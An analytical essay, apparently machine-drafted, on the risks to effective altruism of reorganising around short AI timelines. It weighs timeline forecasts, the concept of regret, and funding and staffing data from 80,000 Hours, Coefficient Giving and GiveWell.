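# What effective altruism stands to lose if it reorganises around short AI timelines that prove wrong

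## The decision, and what it means for short timelines to prove wrong

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find how a given amount of money or time can do the most good, and then try to act on the answer. AFP news agency reporters, in an explainer that The Standard carried in October 2026, traced its roots to an argument the philosopher Peter Singer made in 1972. Singer argued that anyone who agrees we should ruin our clothes to save a drowning child should also make larger sacrifices to save lives abroad, because distance makes no moral difference. In 2007 two finance professionals, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, founded GiveWell, which estimates how much good particular charities do. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income.

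*The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) splits effective altruism into two projects. The first is to work out how to "maximize the good with a given unit of resources", provisionally counting everyone's wellbeing equally. The second is to use those findings to improve the world. This definition doesn't oblige anyone to give, but whatever a person does give should go where it does the most good, so every use of the money competes with every other use.

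A cause area is a broad problem that donors and workers choose between. Richard Chappell, a philosopher at the University of Miami, named three big ones to AFP: global poverty, factory-farmed animals, and global catastrophic risk, which includes the dangers of advanced AI. Effective altruists compare them because they think the differences are huge. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on the movement's website, some charities help 100 or even 1,000 times as many people as others with the same resources. If that is even roughly right, a donor does far more good by choosing well than by doubling the gift. It is fairly easy to compare two malaria charities but much harder to compare malaria with AI, since, as MacAskill concedes, no randomised trial can establish the probability of human extinction over the next two centuries.

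Since 2025, parts of the movement, including the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, have moved people and attention towards AI, partly because they think it may transform the world by about 2030. The extent of this shift is easy to overstate. In AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said that AI safety gets the most emphasis but that global health and development has received much more money for many years. Still, in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) thought the movement was at a crossroads, with some people wanting to return to the "classic" causes and others expecting effective altruism to fade away. Funders, charity directors and students choosing a degree have to decide how much to stake on AI, and the answer depends a good deal on when transformative AI arrives.

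### Transformative AI, and why a timeline is not a date

The term "transformative AI" comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky meant, roughly, AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. One of his more concrete tests was whether AI could do, unaided and at similar cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016.

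His colleague Luke Muehlhauser found that most people new to the definition pictured something far too small. To show the scale intended, he charted six measures of human wellbeing and power across recorded history in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*. On those measures, the changes after the industrial revolution were far larger than those from the Black Death or either world war. The definition is still hard to apply. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that nobody has explained what it would take for advances in AI to cause change on that scale.

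Ord's *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026) offers thresholds that are easier to picture. It counts AI as transformative, or capable enough to change civilisation, once it could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, has put half of all people permanently out of work, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Ord chose this level because plans that mature after that point will probably be seriously disrupted. "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) often means something similar, but definitions differ enough that two forecasters who give different dates may not disagree.

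An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which transformative AI arrives. Ord illustrated this with a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario and a leading voice for early arrival. The forecast concerned AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and Ord sorted it by US presidential term:

| Period | Chance that such AI arrives in it |
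|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% |
| The term after that, to January 2037 | 13% |
| Any later time | 24% |

The next term is the most likely period, but someone who planned only for it would have a 65 percent chance of planning for the wrong one. A plan for a single year would be even more likely to miss. Kokotajlo's distribution peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27 percent chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, but he also gave about a 10 percent chance to dates more than 25 years away, so the median alone conveys little of his forecast.

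Kokotajlo has since changed his forecast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a November forecast that he co-wrote, puts the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent. Even the upper end leaves a 35 percent chance of a later date. "Short timelines" means the view that transformative AI has a substantial chance of arriving by the end of 2030. A person can hold that view and still think a later date is more likely.

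### The charge

Critics of the shift start with the benefits of the older causes. Singer's October 2026 column, *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, cites GiveWell's estimate that the $2.6 billion donors have sent to its recommended charities will save more than 340,000 lives. MacAskill says that in 2016 alone the movement protected 6.5 million children from malaria with bednets and spared 360 million hens from cages. Someone who leaves such work for AI gives up nearly certain benefits for a project whose value depends on a date that experts dispute. They also take that date from a movement that has been overconfident before.

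In *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, posted on the movement's own forum in late 2025, a critic asked with some anguish how people who began by rigorously evaluating charities had come to accept "eschatological arguments based on fake graphs and gut intuition". The post cites a survey in which 76 percent of AI experts thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI. Another forum essay, *Why I'm skeptical about unproven causes*, argues that until people get better at prediction, they should fall back on work whose results they can reliably predict.

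A whole community might also fool itself about short timelines. In a comment on Häberli's *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* (2025), a user called Forumite recalled Paul Ehrlich's *Population Bomb* and futurists' past fears that nanotechnology would produce "grey goo". Forumite suspected that the end of the world is a gripping idea for a certain type of mind, and that people who doubt short timelines may now lose status and funding within effective altruism.

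How much of the charge stands up? The benefits given up are real, though GiveWell's totals are estimates too and "certain" goes a little far. The experts do disagree. But the survey proves less than the critic wants, because a researcher who answers "unlikely" may well allow a one-in-ten chance, as one reader replied under the post. (Another reader pointed out that people translate such words into numbers very differently.)

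The accusation of past overconfidence has the least support. The critic's main examples are Ray Kurzweil and Elon Musk, who do not speak for effective altruism, and some dates that slipped during 2025. The post contains no scored record of effective altruists' own forecasts. Some of the dates that slipped have since moved earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that a company would value above its entire staff of software engineers from late 2029 to mid 2028, and the November update moved it earlier still. *Effective altruism is this century’s biggest idea*, an October 2026 leader from The Economist that the Hindustan Times reprinted, credits effective altruists with "repeated success" in predicting AI's rapid progress. That counts in their favour, but someone can be right about the speed of progress and wrong about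 when it transforms the world. Forecasters should change their minds when evidence comes in, but a donor who sees a forecast move by a year or more in each direction should also put little weight on any single version of it.

Defenders of work on AI have two main replies. The first is that effective altruism can hedge by keeping some money and people where they will do good if transformative AI comes late, so that a failed forecast does less harm. The second is that it can choose timeline-robust work, which keeps most of its value whether transformative AI comes early or late.

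A bet, unlike a hedge, accepts losses if the forecast fails in exchange for a larger gain if it holds. Ord recommends that governments and academics hedge against early AI. He worries that people already working on AI may have gone beyond hedging to betting, though he admits in the Forethought essay that he cannot see their whole portfolio.

### Regret is not the same as error

Regret, in the sense that matters here, is a quantity: the value of the best choice one could have made, given how things turned out, minus the value of the choice one did make. In symbols, if V(a, s) is the good that choice a does when the world turns out as s, then

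regret(a, s) = max over b of V(b, s) − V(a, s),

where b ranges over every choice that was open at the time. Regret is zero if one happened to pick the best option and positive otherwise.

In an invented example, a year of someone's work does 10 units of good in global health whenever AI arrives. In AI safety, the same year does 40 units if AI arrives by 2030 and 2 units if it arrives later. If she chooses AI safety and AI comes late, her regret (the extra good she would have done in the other field) is 8 units. If she chooses global health and AI comes early, her regret is 30. If she gives early arrival a 30 percent chance, her expected good from AI safety is 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 2 = 13.4 units, against 10 for global health. AI safety is then the better choice if she wants to do the most good on average, even though she has a 70 percent chance of regretting it.

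This is why regretting a decision should be kept separate from judging it a mistake. A decision was sound if the evidence available at the time justified it, whatever happened later. If transformative AI has not arrived by 2031, that will not refute her 30 percent forecast, which gave that outcome a 70 percent chance.

The missed date is some evidence about whose forecasts to trust. A forecaster who gave short timelines a 30 percent chance gave a 70 percent chance to what then happened. Her colleague who said 90 percent gave it only a 10 percent chance, so the evidence favours her over him by seven to one. It slightly favours a sceptic who said 5 percent over her, and an observer who trusted the two equally beforehand should now lean towards the sceptic by about 58 to 42. Confident forecasters lose much more credibility when they are wrong. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic,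 said in early 2025 that systems amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly exist by 2030, as Ord's Forethought essay records. If there were still no such systems in 2031, that would count heavily against his forecast.

In 2016 Karnofsky made the cautious claim that transformative AI had at least a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years, and said this belief was important to ranking the cause as highly as Open Philanthropy planned to. If transformative AI has not arrived by the end of 2036, that will not show he was wrong. A critic would have to argue that the evidence available in 2016 did not support 10 percent, or that a 10 percent chance was too small to justify the money.

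An unsound decision can also turn out well. Suppose someone moves into AI safety only because his friends have, and AI arrives in 2029 and his work proves useful. His choice was still unsound, even though he has nothing to regret. If Forumite is right about status and funding, quite a few people could be in his position.

People making this choice often have reason to fear regret either way. Patrick Hoang, a first-year college student, commented on Häberli's post in January 2025 that he saw a 25 percent chance of AI that can do AI research by itself by 2040, and a 50 percent chance by 2060. He could rush through his degree to get into AI safety, but he would have shallow skills and little experience if the technology came late. If he studied at the normal pace and it came soon, he would miss the decisions that mattered. He chose the normal pace, and said he would willingly give up a quarter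 of his impact to do so.

### Three ways to be disappointed

Someone who moved to AI work in 2026 could come to regret it for three reasons: AI came late, it came on time but the safety work did not help, or it came but changed less than expected. Short timelines would have proved wrong only in the first case.

Effective altruists themselves take seriously the possibility that safety work doesn't help. *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, a 2026 post by henryaj, a blogger who has been in the movement since about 2013, argues that effective altruists saw AI coming and then helped to build it. Paul Christiano and Amodei, both early effective altruists, co-invented the training method that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, and they meant it as a safety technique. The blogger admits that all this might have happened anyway. But if the complaint is right, an accurate forecast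 only made things worse, and it would have been welcome for AI to arrive later.

It is hard to tell whether transformative AI is late or has arrived and changed less than expected. Ord, writing for Forethought, compares the approach of AGI to hikers walking up into a cloud, who cannot say exactly when they entered it. A February 2026 piece in *Nature* argued that current systems count as AGI, but Ord would set the bar higher. In 2031, people could easily look at the same economy and disagree about which had happened. The sensible test is whether the systems can do what forecasters described. If they still cannot, AI is late. If they can, and the world has absorbed them without much upheaval, the change was smaller than expected.

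AI arrival dates fall into three periods: early (by the end of 2030), middle (2031 to 2040) and late (after 2040). Timelines "run long" in both the middle and the late case, but the loss is much larger in the late case. Someone who leaves global health for AI in 2026 and never goes back gives up seven years of global health work if AI arrives in 2033, and thirty-four if it arrives in 2060.

The value of the extra years also depends on the length of the delay. Effective altruism would lose comparatively little if a 2030 forecast missed by three years, and a modest delay can even make slow projects more valuable. Ord estimates in the Forethought essay that a book needs about five years from first plan to real influence, and doctorates and new research fields are similarly slow. A project of that kind begun in 2026 would be too late for 2028 but ready by 2033. By 2060, much of its detail would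 be useless. There were no large language models nine years before Ord wrote, and he thinks that even by 2035 the leading companies and the politics could be different, and the public could have stopped listening to warnings about AI.

The reason for a delay also matters. Lifland and colleagues assumed in their forecast that nobody would deliberately slow AI down by much. If governments or companies did so, and transformative AI came in 2045, the delay would not prove the forecast wrong. If safety advocates had helped bring about the slowdown, the shift into AI work might have helped cause the delay that made it look mistaken. The critic on the forum anticipated this defence and feared that people would use it regardless of the facts. Anyone who offers it should therefore be able to point to laws that passed or training runs that stopped, and show that these explain the delay.

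## Finding out how much money and talent has moved

A rising share of money and people for AI doesn't show that older causes ended up with less than they would otherwise have had. Critics of the shift need evidence of that loss, but they assume that AI's money and people came out of older causes. The Economist, in an editorial reprinted by the Hindustan Times, complained that many effective altruists feel bound to prevent distant risks "even if that starves today's good causes".

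Suppose a funder gave $80 million to global health and $20 million to AI safety last year, and gives $80 million and $60 million this year. Global health's share has fallen from 80 percent to 57 percent, but the amount it receives hasn't changed. Whether it lost anything depends on what would have happened to the extra $40 million if the funder had never taken an interest in AI. If she would have kept it in the bank, AI safety gained and global health lost nothing. If she would have split it in the old proportions, global health has $32 million less than it would have had. And if she had cut global health to $40 million to pay for AI safety, the money would plainly have moved from one to the other.

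Attention can shift to AI without any money or staff moving. A conference can give half its talks to AI while everyone in the audience keeps the same job and the same monthly donation to a malaria charity. Global health would not have lost any money or staff at that point, though it may later if students who would have chosen it never hear about it.

In practice, one can track a cause's budget and headcount over several years, then estimate what its donors and workers would have done otherwise. The second step is much harder, particularly when estimating what the workers would have done.

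### The 80,000 Hours shift

The careers adviser 80,000 Hours is the best-documented case of resources moving. In March 2025 it announced that it would focus on helping people work on the transition to a world with AGI. Its staff thought it plausible, though "far from guaranteed", that the leading AI companies would develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. They believed there was a limited time to influence AGI before laws and norms settled, and that their organisation could help more people do so. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the top problem since 2016, and it kept that ranking but changed how its staff spent their time.

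Readers could expect no new articles on subjects unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future. The job board would keep listing other roles but set a higher bar for them, and old articles would stay online but be promoted less. Staff would do "little to no investigation" into careers in other cause areas, which they admitted would leave those areas more neglected. They would judge work by how much it helped AI go better, so an article on engineered pandemics could still qualify. They said they were "taking a bet" that might not pay off, but thought the expected benefits justified it.

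The shift to AI changed some of their work more than the rest. The staff pointed out that adding other jobs to the job board takes little away from finding AI jobs, while every article on another topic means one fewer on AI. Their careers advisers already favoured people interested in AI, so advising changed less than the podcast, which had covered all sorts of subjects. One reader wanted them to launch the AI work as a separate organisation, so that a careers service for all causes could survive. A member of staff replied that the key decision was how to use the resources they already had, including staff time and the website. By that account, they transferred existing resources from other causes to AI.

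The change was extensive at 80,000 Hours, which started a YouTube channel called AI in Context and by April 2026 was advertising its podcast as "the most important conversations about artificial intelligence". All twelve posts in its newsletter from 24 September to 30 November were about AI (80,000 Hours, 2026). But in September 2026 the menu above its *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* still listed the older causes of factory farming and global health among the site's core problems.

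Meanwhile, the forecast behind the strategy moved later. Until January 2026, 80,000 Hours' own copy of its announcement, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, referred to "AGI by 2030". Staff then changed this to "within the next decade" and explained in a footnote that they now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though they gave neither period more than a 50% chance. 80,000 Hours kept the same strategy. That is defensible, because a belief that AGI will probably come within ten years or so can support much the same work, but the strategy no longer rests on the date that first justified it.

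On 30 November 2026 the organisation, which had already been redirecting its own staff, began asking other people to leave their jobs. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, a podcast episode that 80,000 Hours also published as an essay, Rodriguez warned that AI could pass a point of no return within 12 to 18 months. She used to answer "maybe" when people asked her whether to switch to AI safety, because many of them were saving children's lives or sparing animals from torture. Now she asked them to stop that work, make a plan within the week and apply for several AI safety jobs before Christmas. She added that they could return to their previous work if humanity got through this.

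Rodriguez admits that there may be more time than she fears, and the footnote may be months older than her appeal. Still, anyone who takes their timeline from 80,000 Hours should notice that it has published both. Her list of what most needs doing came from Claire Zabel, the short-timelines lead at Coefficient Giving. Rodriguez disclosed that Coefficient Giving is one of 80,000 Hours' biggest funders and also funds some of the groups she recommends.

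An appeal for people to switch to AI safety isn't evidence that anyone has. Rodriguez does give the example of Calum Best, who left global health for AI safety after two years of hesitation. Her other example, Anca Florescu, had spent about 15 years running operations at an education company, so no effective altruist cause loses her if she goes into AI safety. Rodriguez also reports that many people drop out once they see how much work the switch takes, so the appeal will probably move far fewer people than it reaches.

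### Where the money went

Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, make almost all their grants on the advice of Coefficient Giving. In the organisation's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger reported that Coefficient Giving had directed over $1 billion in 2025, up by more than half from 2024. Its grants for technical AI safety research rose from $46 million to $157 million. Since the whole budget grew by at least $330 million, the extra $111 million for safety research could have come entirely from that growth. Berger added that nearly every fund had a higher budget for 2026 and that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. But he acknowledged "some zero-sum budget decisions" between causes, so AI and global health still compete for some of the money.

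The couple's record is evidence against the charge. Forbes India reported in February 2026 that the largest share of their giving, which then came to more than $4 billion, had gone to global health, including $308 million to the Malaria Consortium. But a running total changes slowly, and a donor who favoured health for ten years and then AI for two could still have given more to health overall. For 2025 alone, Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) puts grants for people and farm animals together at over $400 million, or about two fifths of the year's total. Global health on its own got less than that, and may not have been the largest item.

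In 2026 the balance shifted back towards global health. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced a rise from the $175 million it had promised seven months earlier. GiveWell had reported that Coefficient expected the original sum to be a little over 10 percent of its giving for the year. If the rest of the budget stayed the same, the new sum would be about 40 percent. In August GiveWell made its largest grant ever, $276 million for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, of which Coefficient Giving provided $212 million.

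Coefficient's main reason for the rise was that it expects much more money for global health in future, from the couple's foundation and other donors, and wants to save lives now while doing so is cheaper. A secondary reason was that transformative AI, if it goes well, could make the world far richer and reduce the need for aid, so a donor with a fixed sum for global health should spend it sooner. Belief in short timelines has therefore moved money towards global health as well as AI safety. But Coefficient calls this a one-off surge. Some of the money has been brought forward from later years, and less will be available in those years if the expected donors don't appear.

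GiveWell's figures give little evidence that it is losing money or staff. It approved $418 million of grants in its 2025 grant year, over 20 percent more than in 2024 (GiveWell, 2026). By the middle of 2026 it had committed over $400 million in further grants, and it expected to reach about $1 billion for the year (*Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). It had also expanded its research team from 38 people to 79 in two years.

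GiveWell's funding threshold is another way to check whether donors are moving their money to AI. GiveWell aims to fund every programme it finds above a certain level of cost-effectiveness, so it would have to raise that level if it were losing too much money to AI. Early in 2026 it lowered the level from 8 times its benchmark to 6 times, which it estimates will allow about $90 million of grants it might otherwise have turned down. GiveWell says that needs still far exceed what it expects to raise. But a health programme that lost its funding in 2025 may well have lost it to American aid cuts rather than to AI. About $53 million of GiveWell's grants that year went to addressing those cuts.

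| Funder and purpose | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, all causes | under $700M (implied) | over $1bn | higher budgets for nearly every fund |
| Coefficient Giving, technical AI safety | $46M | $157M | – |
| Coefficient Giving, people and farm animals together | – | over $400M | – |
| Coefficient Giving, allocation to GiveWell's recommendations | – | – | $1bn, up from $175M |
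| GiveWell, all grants | under $350M (implied) | $418M | about $1bn expected |

The rows overlap because Coefficient pays for many of the grants that GiveWell recommends. Adding both billion-dollar figures for 2026 would count much of the same money twice.

Half a year's grants can be a poor guide to the full year's. In *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, a tally of funding by cause posted on the movement's forum, a user called Jacco first concluded that AI and other long-term priorities were crowding out global health. Jacco had estimated GiveWell's 2025 grants by doubling those from the first half of the year. A reader replied that GiveWell expected to grant $350 million, $155 million more than the estimate, and Jacco withdrew the conclusion. GiveWell's eventual total was more than twice the original estimate.

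Another reader compared 2024 with 2022 using the same data and found that global health had fallen by 9 percent, work on existential risk and the long-term future by 13 percent, and animal welfare by 23 percent. So in the years just before the shift, the category that contains AI shrank faster than global health.

The public figures are weakest for animal welfare. The 23 percent fall comes from Jacco's count, which left out several funders, and a broader comparison by Luke Moore and Sjir Hoeijmakers found that total funding across all causes rose between 2023 and 2024. Coefficient's $400 million isn't broken down between people and animals, and according to a user in the thread *Eric Dalva's quick takes*, Coefficient now shows only selected grants on its funds' pages. The best source is probably the *EA Grants Database*, a public website that gathers what the main funders publish. A critic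 who thinks that AI has reduced funding for farmed animals could be right, but would have to check the database grant by grant.

Work on other catastrophic risks may also have lost money and staff. Jacco looked at Coefficient's grants within that category and found more money for AI and about the same as before for everything else. A reader found this hard to reconcile with the fact that ALLFED, which works on feeding people after a global disaster, had had to downsize massively, and that two other research groups on global risks had shrunk. These cuts don't show that their funding went to AI instead, but they are a reason to look for losses beyond malaria and hen welfare.

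### Money that AI itself created

Some of the money going to AI was never likely to reach a malaria charity. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $34 million of grants in 2025, and the forum post *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* put AI's share at 86 percent. Because the fund supports work on catastrophic risks, it would probably not have spent that money on bednets.

Some of the money comes from the rising value of AI companies. Tuna and Moskovitz had a stake in Anthropic that Forbes India valued at $500 million in mid-November 2025, and they had put it into a non-profit vehicle so that any large return would go to philanthropy. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, estimated the next wave of funding at $40 billion a year and tied it to two stock market listings. That is about forty times what Coefficient directed in 2025, so it is safer not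 to count on it. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, noted in November that one of the two companies, Anthropic, had gone public. Chen also suspected that established funders such as Moskovitz depend heavily on AI valuations. If so, a crash would cut the money for AI safety, and Coefficient's surge in global health giving also depends on volatile assets.

People could still regret spending this new money on AI, even though no older cause ever had it. A newly rich Anthropic employee can buy bednets as easily as AI safety research. Showing that her money is new would establish that she took nothing away from global health, but bednets might still have done more good.

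### What members think, and where they would have worked

The movement's own survey is a poor guide to what changed in 2025, because its latest results are from 2024. Ballan, in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, summarised the answers of roughly 1,850 people. Around 70 percent rated AI risks a top or near-top priority, and about the same share rated global health and poverty that highly. AI was slightly more likely to be a respondent's single top cause. Global health dominated the early surveys, which began in 2015. Only AI and animal welfare had risen steadily since the survey first included them.

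Members who were more involved in the movement leaned further towards AI:

- Across all respondents, the average preferred share of resources was 35.0 percent for long-term causes, 36.6 percent for near-term work on people and 24.3 percent for near-term work on animals.
- Among highly engaged respondents, the figures were 38.9 percent, 29.6 percent and 26.1 percent.

The averages for all respondents are only rough, because they add up to more than 100 percent once the 10.0 percent for other causes is included. The highly engaged are presumably the people most likely to run organisations and make grants, which would help to explain why the movement looks more focused on AI in public than its members' preferences would suggest. But even the highly engaged wanted more than half of resources to go to people and animals alive now. Members hadn't abandoned the older causes before the shift, but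 we can't tell from these results whether they have since. The results also record opinions rather than job changes, so they can't be used to count how many people left global health for AI. A 2025 survey would have helped, and a reader asked under Ballan's summary why there hadn't been one.

There is better evidence that AI safety has gained people than that other causes have lost them. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, has grown from five fellows in its first cohort to several cohorts a year of around 100 each, according to Berger's letter. The programme reports that over 80 percent of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. It began as a way to prepare software engineers for the field, so some of its fellows would presumably have written software otherwise. Berger also says that Coefficient competes for some recruits with AI companies, where they could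 earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work. Those recruits would probably have worked on AI even if they had turned Coefficient down.

The older causes have also been recruiting, as GiveWell's larger research team shows. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* puts Coefficient's budget for effective giving and careers at about $30 million for 2026, up from around $10 million a year. The 2026 budget roughly equals the total Coefficient Giving reported spending on the programme since 2022, and part of the programme's purpose is to raise donations for global health. Robinson told AFP that the movement is growing again after difficult years following the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. A growing movement can send more people into AI without taking any from global health, though it may still send fewer into global health than it otherwise would have.

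The figures can't show where people would otherwise have worked. Suppose that 100 people join AI safety organisations in 2027, of whom 10 leave global health charities, 60 leave software companies and 30 come straight from university. A count of résumés would suggest that global health had lost 10 people. But if 20 of the graduates would have gone into global health without an appeal like Rodriguez's, the true loss is 30. The count misses those 20 because they never worked for a charity. The only way to find them is to ask new recruits what they would have done instead, ideally before they come to believe that they would always have chosen AI.

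## Judging how likely it is that timelines run long

The loss grows with the delay, so anyone considering a move into AI safety needs some idea of how likely each arrival date is. But many prominent forecasters brought their dates forward in early 2025, pushed them back later that year, and brought them forward again in 2026.

### What forecasters expect

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In their November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues all thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed AI down. By this they meant, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it and fire all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

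The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but thinks some people have taken it too far. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat under 50 percent. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody slowed down and nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. Short timelines have also reached the general press. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), an article for the military news site Defense One, reported experts' view that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

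Other forecasters gave much later dates, though they did so before November. In his Forethought essay, Ord put his median for transformative AI at 2038, with an 80 percent interval from 3 to 100 years, so he thought there was a one-in-ten chance that it would take more than a century. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, expected AI to take over all remote work by about 2045. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus expected AGI in November 2033, according to Rob Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026), recorded in January. Wiblin hosts the podcast of 80,000 Hours, the careers adviser that reorganised around AI. By July, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he had brought his own forecast forward by about a year.

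| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What has to arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can replace all of a company's AI researchers | Probably in 2027, barring a slowdown |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | November 2026 | The same | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Rob Wiblin | July 2026 | Fully automated AI research and development | "Imaginable" in 2027, "plausible" in 2028 |
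| Metaculus users | January 2026 | The first general AI system | Median November 2033 |
| Toby Ord | Early 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038 |
| Ege Erdil | 2025 | AI that can do all remote work | Median 2045 |

The AI Futures Project's and Erdil's dates in this table are 18 years apart, but they are for different milestones. An AI company could stop needing human researchers well before AI could do every remote job in the economy, so both dates could be right. Even one person's dates depend heavily on the milestone. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo's medians for AI that could replace a company's programmers and for AI that matched top experts were about two years apart. Anyone who expects governments to slow AI down also has reason to add time to the AI Futures Project's dates.

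To compare the forecasts, one has to turn each into a chance that transformative AI arrives by the end of 2030. Ord did this himself, near enough, when he wrote that he saw about a one-in-five chance of it in the next five years. Erdil gave only a median, but Ord noticed that most forecasters' distributions have the same lopsided shape and differ mainly in how far they stretch. Ord's own distribution reaches 10 percent after 3 years, a quarter of the way to his median. A quarter of the way to Erdil's median is 5 years, which gives about 10 percent by 2030. (This may be slightly low, because AI could transform the world before it could do every remote job.)

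The same method gives about 30 percent for Metaculus, whose median was nearly eight years away in January. Kokotajlo's spring forecast, which had a median of 2030, gives about 50 percent. The average of 10, 20, 30 and 50 is 27.5 percent, which is a reasonable starting point but leaves out everything people learned from the summer onwards.

### Why the dates moved twice in 2025

Forecasters brought their dates forward in early 2025 because of "reasoning models", which OpenAI had begun to release in late 2024. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and they could suddenly do many things that earlier models had failed badly at. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in January 2025 that his company knew how to build AGI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who is usually more cautious, thought it was probably three to five years away. The *AI 2027* scenario then got huge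 coverage. As Wiblin points out, its authors expected a superhuman coder about a year and a half later than in their story, but most readers took away the date in the title.

AI companies had trained the reasoning models on maths and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Many people were excited because they hoped the skill would carry over to work that is harder to check. Their hope came from earlier training in following instructions, which had carried over surprisingly well. But a model that could solve difficult maths problems still couldn't reliably book a flight. One senior employee of an AI company told Wiblin that this lengthened his timeline because it ruled out one route to very rapid progress.

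The improvement also looked hard to repeat. Wiblin said more than two thirds of it came from giving the models longer to think. Going from no thinking time to a minute was feasible, but the world didn't have enough chips to give every question ten minutes or a hundred. Ord estimated that the new kind of training might use computing power only a millionth as efficiently as the older kind, in which a model learns to predict the next word. The AI Futures Project found that its forecasting model hadn't accounted for AI getting harder to improve as researchers use up the easy discoveries. Including this added one to two years to the group's forecast. Over 2025 as a whole, the Metaculus median moved from July 2031 to November 2033.

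By the time Wiblin published this explanation, the mood had changed again. Over December, tens of thousands of programmers had found that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, could finish substantial projects on its own. In July Wiblin said his earlier episode might be the worst-timed thing he had ever published, and he withdrew much of the argument about cost. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had found that AI completed tasks for around 3 percent of what a human would cost, even as the tasks got longer. The models were thinking for longer largely because people were giving them bigger jobs. Nobody had settled the other question, whether skill at checkable work carries over to everything else.

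### How fast AI moved in 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, produces a closely watched measure of AI progress. Its researchers estimate how long a human professional would need for software tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. This time doubled about every seven months until mid-2024 and about every four months afterwards, or eightfold a year. By July the best models had reached the limit of METR's tests, somewhere between 12 and 24 hours of human work.

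That is very fast, but Wiblin gives good reasons not to use it to predict when AGI will arrive. METR's tasks are fairly tidy pieces of programming, which is probably what AI does best. METR also timed people who had never seen the code before, and an employee who knew it well might need only a tenth of the time. The 50 percent success rate matters too because, as a rule of thumb, a model that succeeds half the time always completes a third of the tasks, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. A company would still need its engineers if only they could do that last third.

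The AI Futures Project had relied on these task lengths in its own model but became unhappy with them. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows how long a task AI would have to be able to complete before it could replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite length would be enough. The three preferred to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies and extrapolate from that.

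AI did much worse at messier work. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, put models in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. Both opened and served customers, but the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, and its AI manager ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them. The shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000, mostly because of rent. Most new cafés fail under human managers too, so these losses are only weak evidence that AI manages badly. In a separate test that simulates a month of office work, the best model fully completed only about 3 percent of the tasks. Wiblin thought AI had gone from catastrophic failure to mere failure, and nobody could tell whether it was improving faster or slower at this kind of work than at programming. Newer models have come out since July and may do better.

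The strongest reason to expect early arrival is that AI has begun to speed up AI research, which could produce better AI that speeds up research further. Anthropic said in the first half of 2026 that its model Claude wrote 80 percent of the code the company adopted. It also reported that in 64 percent of the cases it tested, one model, Mythos, suggested a better research direction than its staff had chosen. But Anthropic had picked cases where the researchers thought they had gone wrong. Where they thought they had chosen well, Mythos did better only 20 percent of the time. AI judged the results in both sets of cases.

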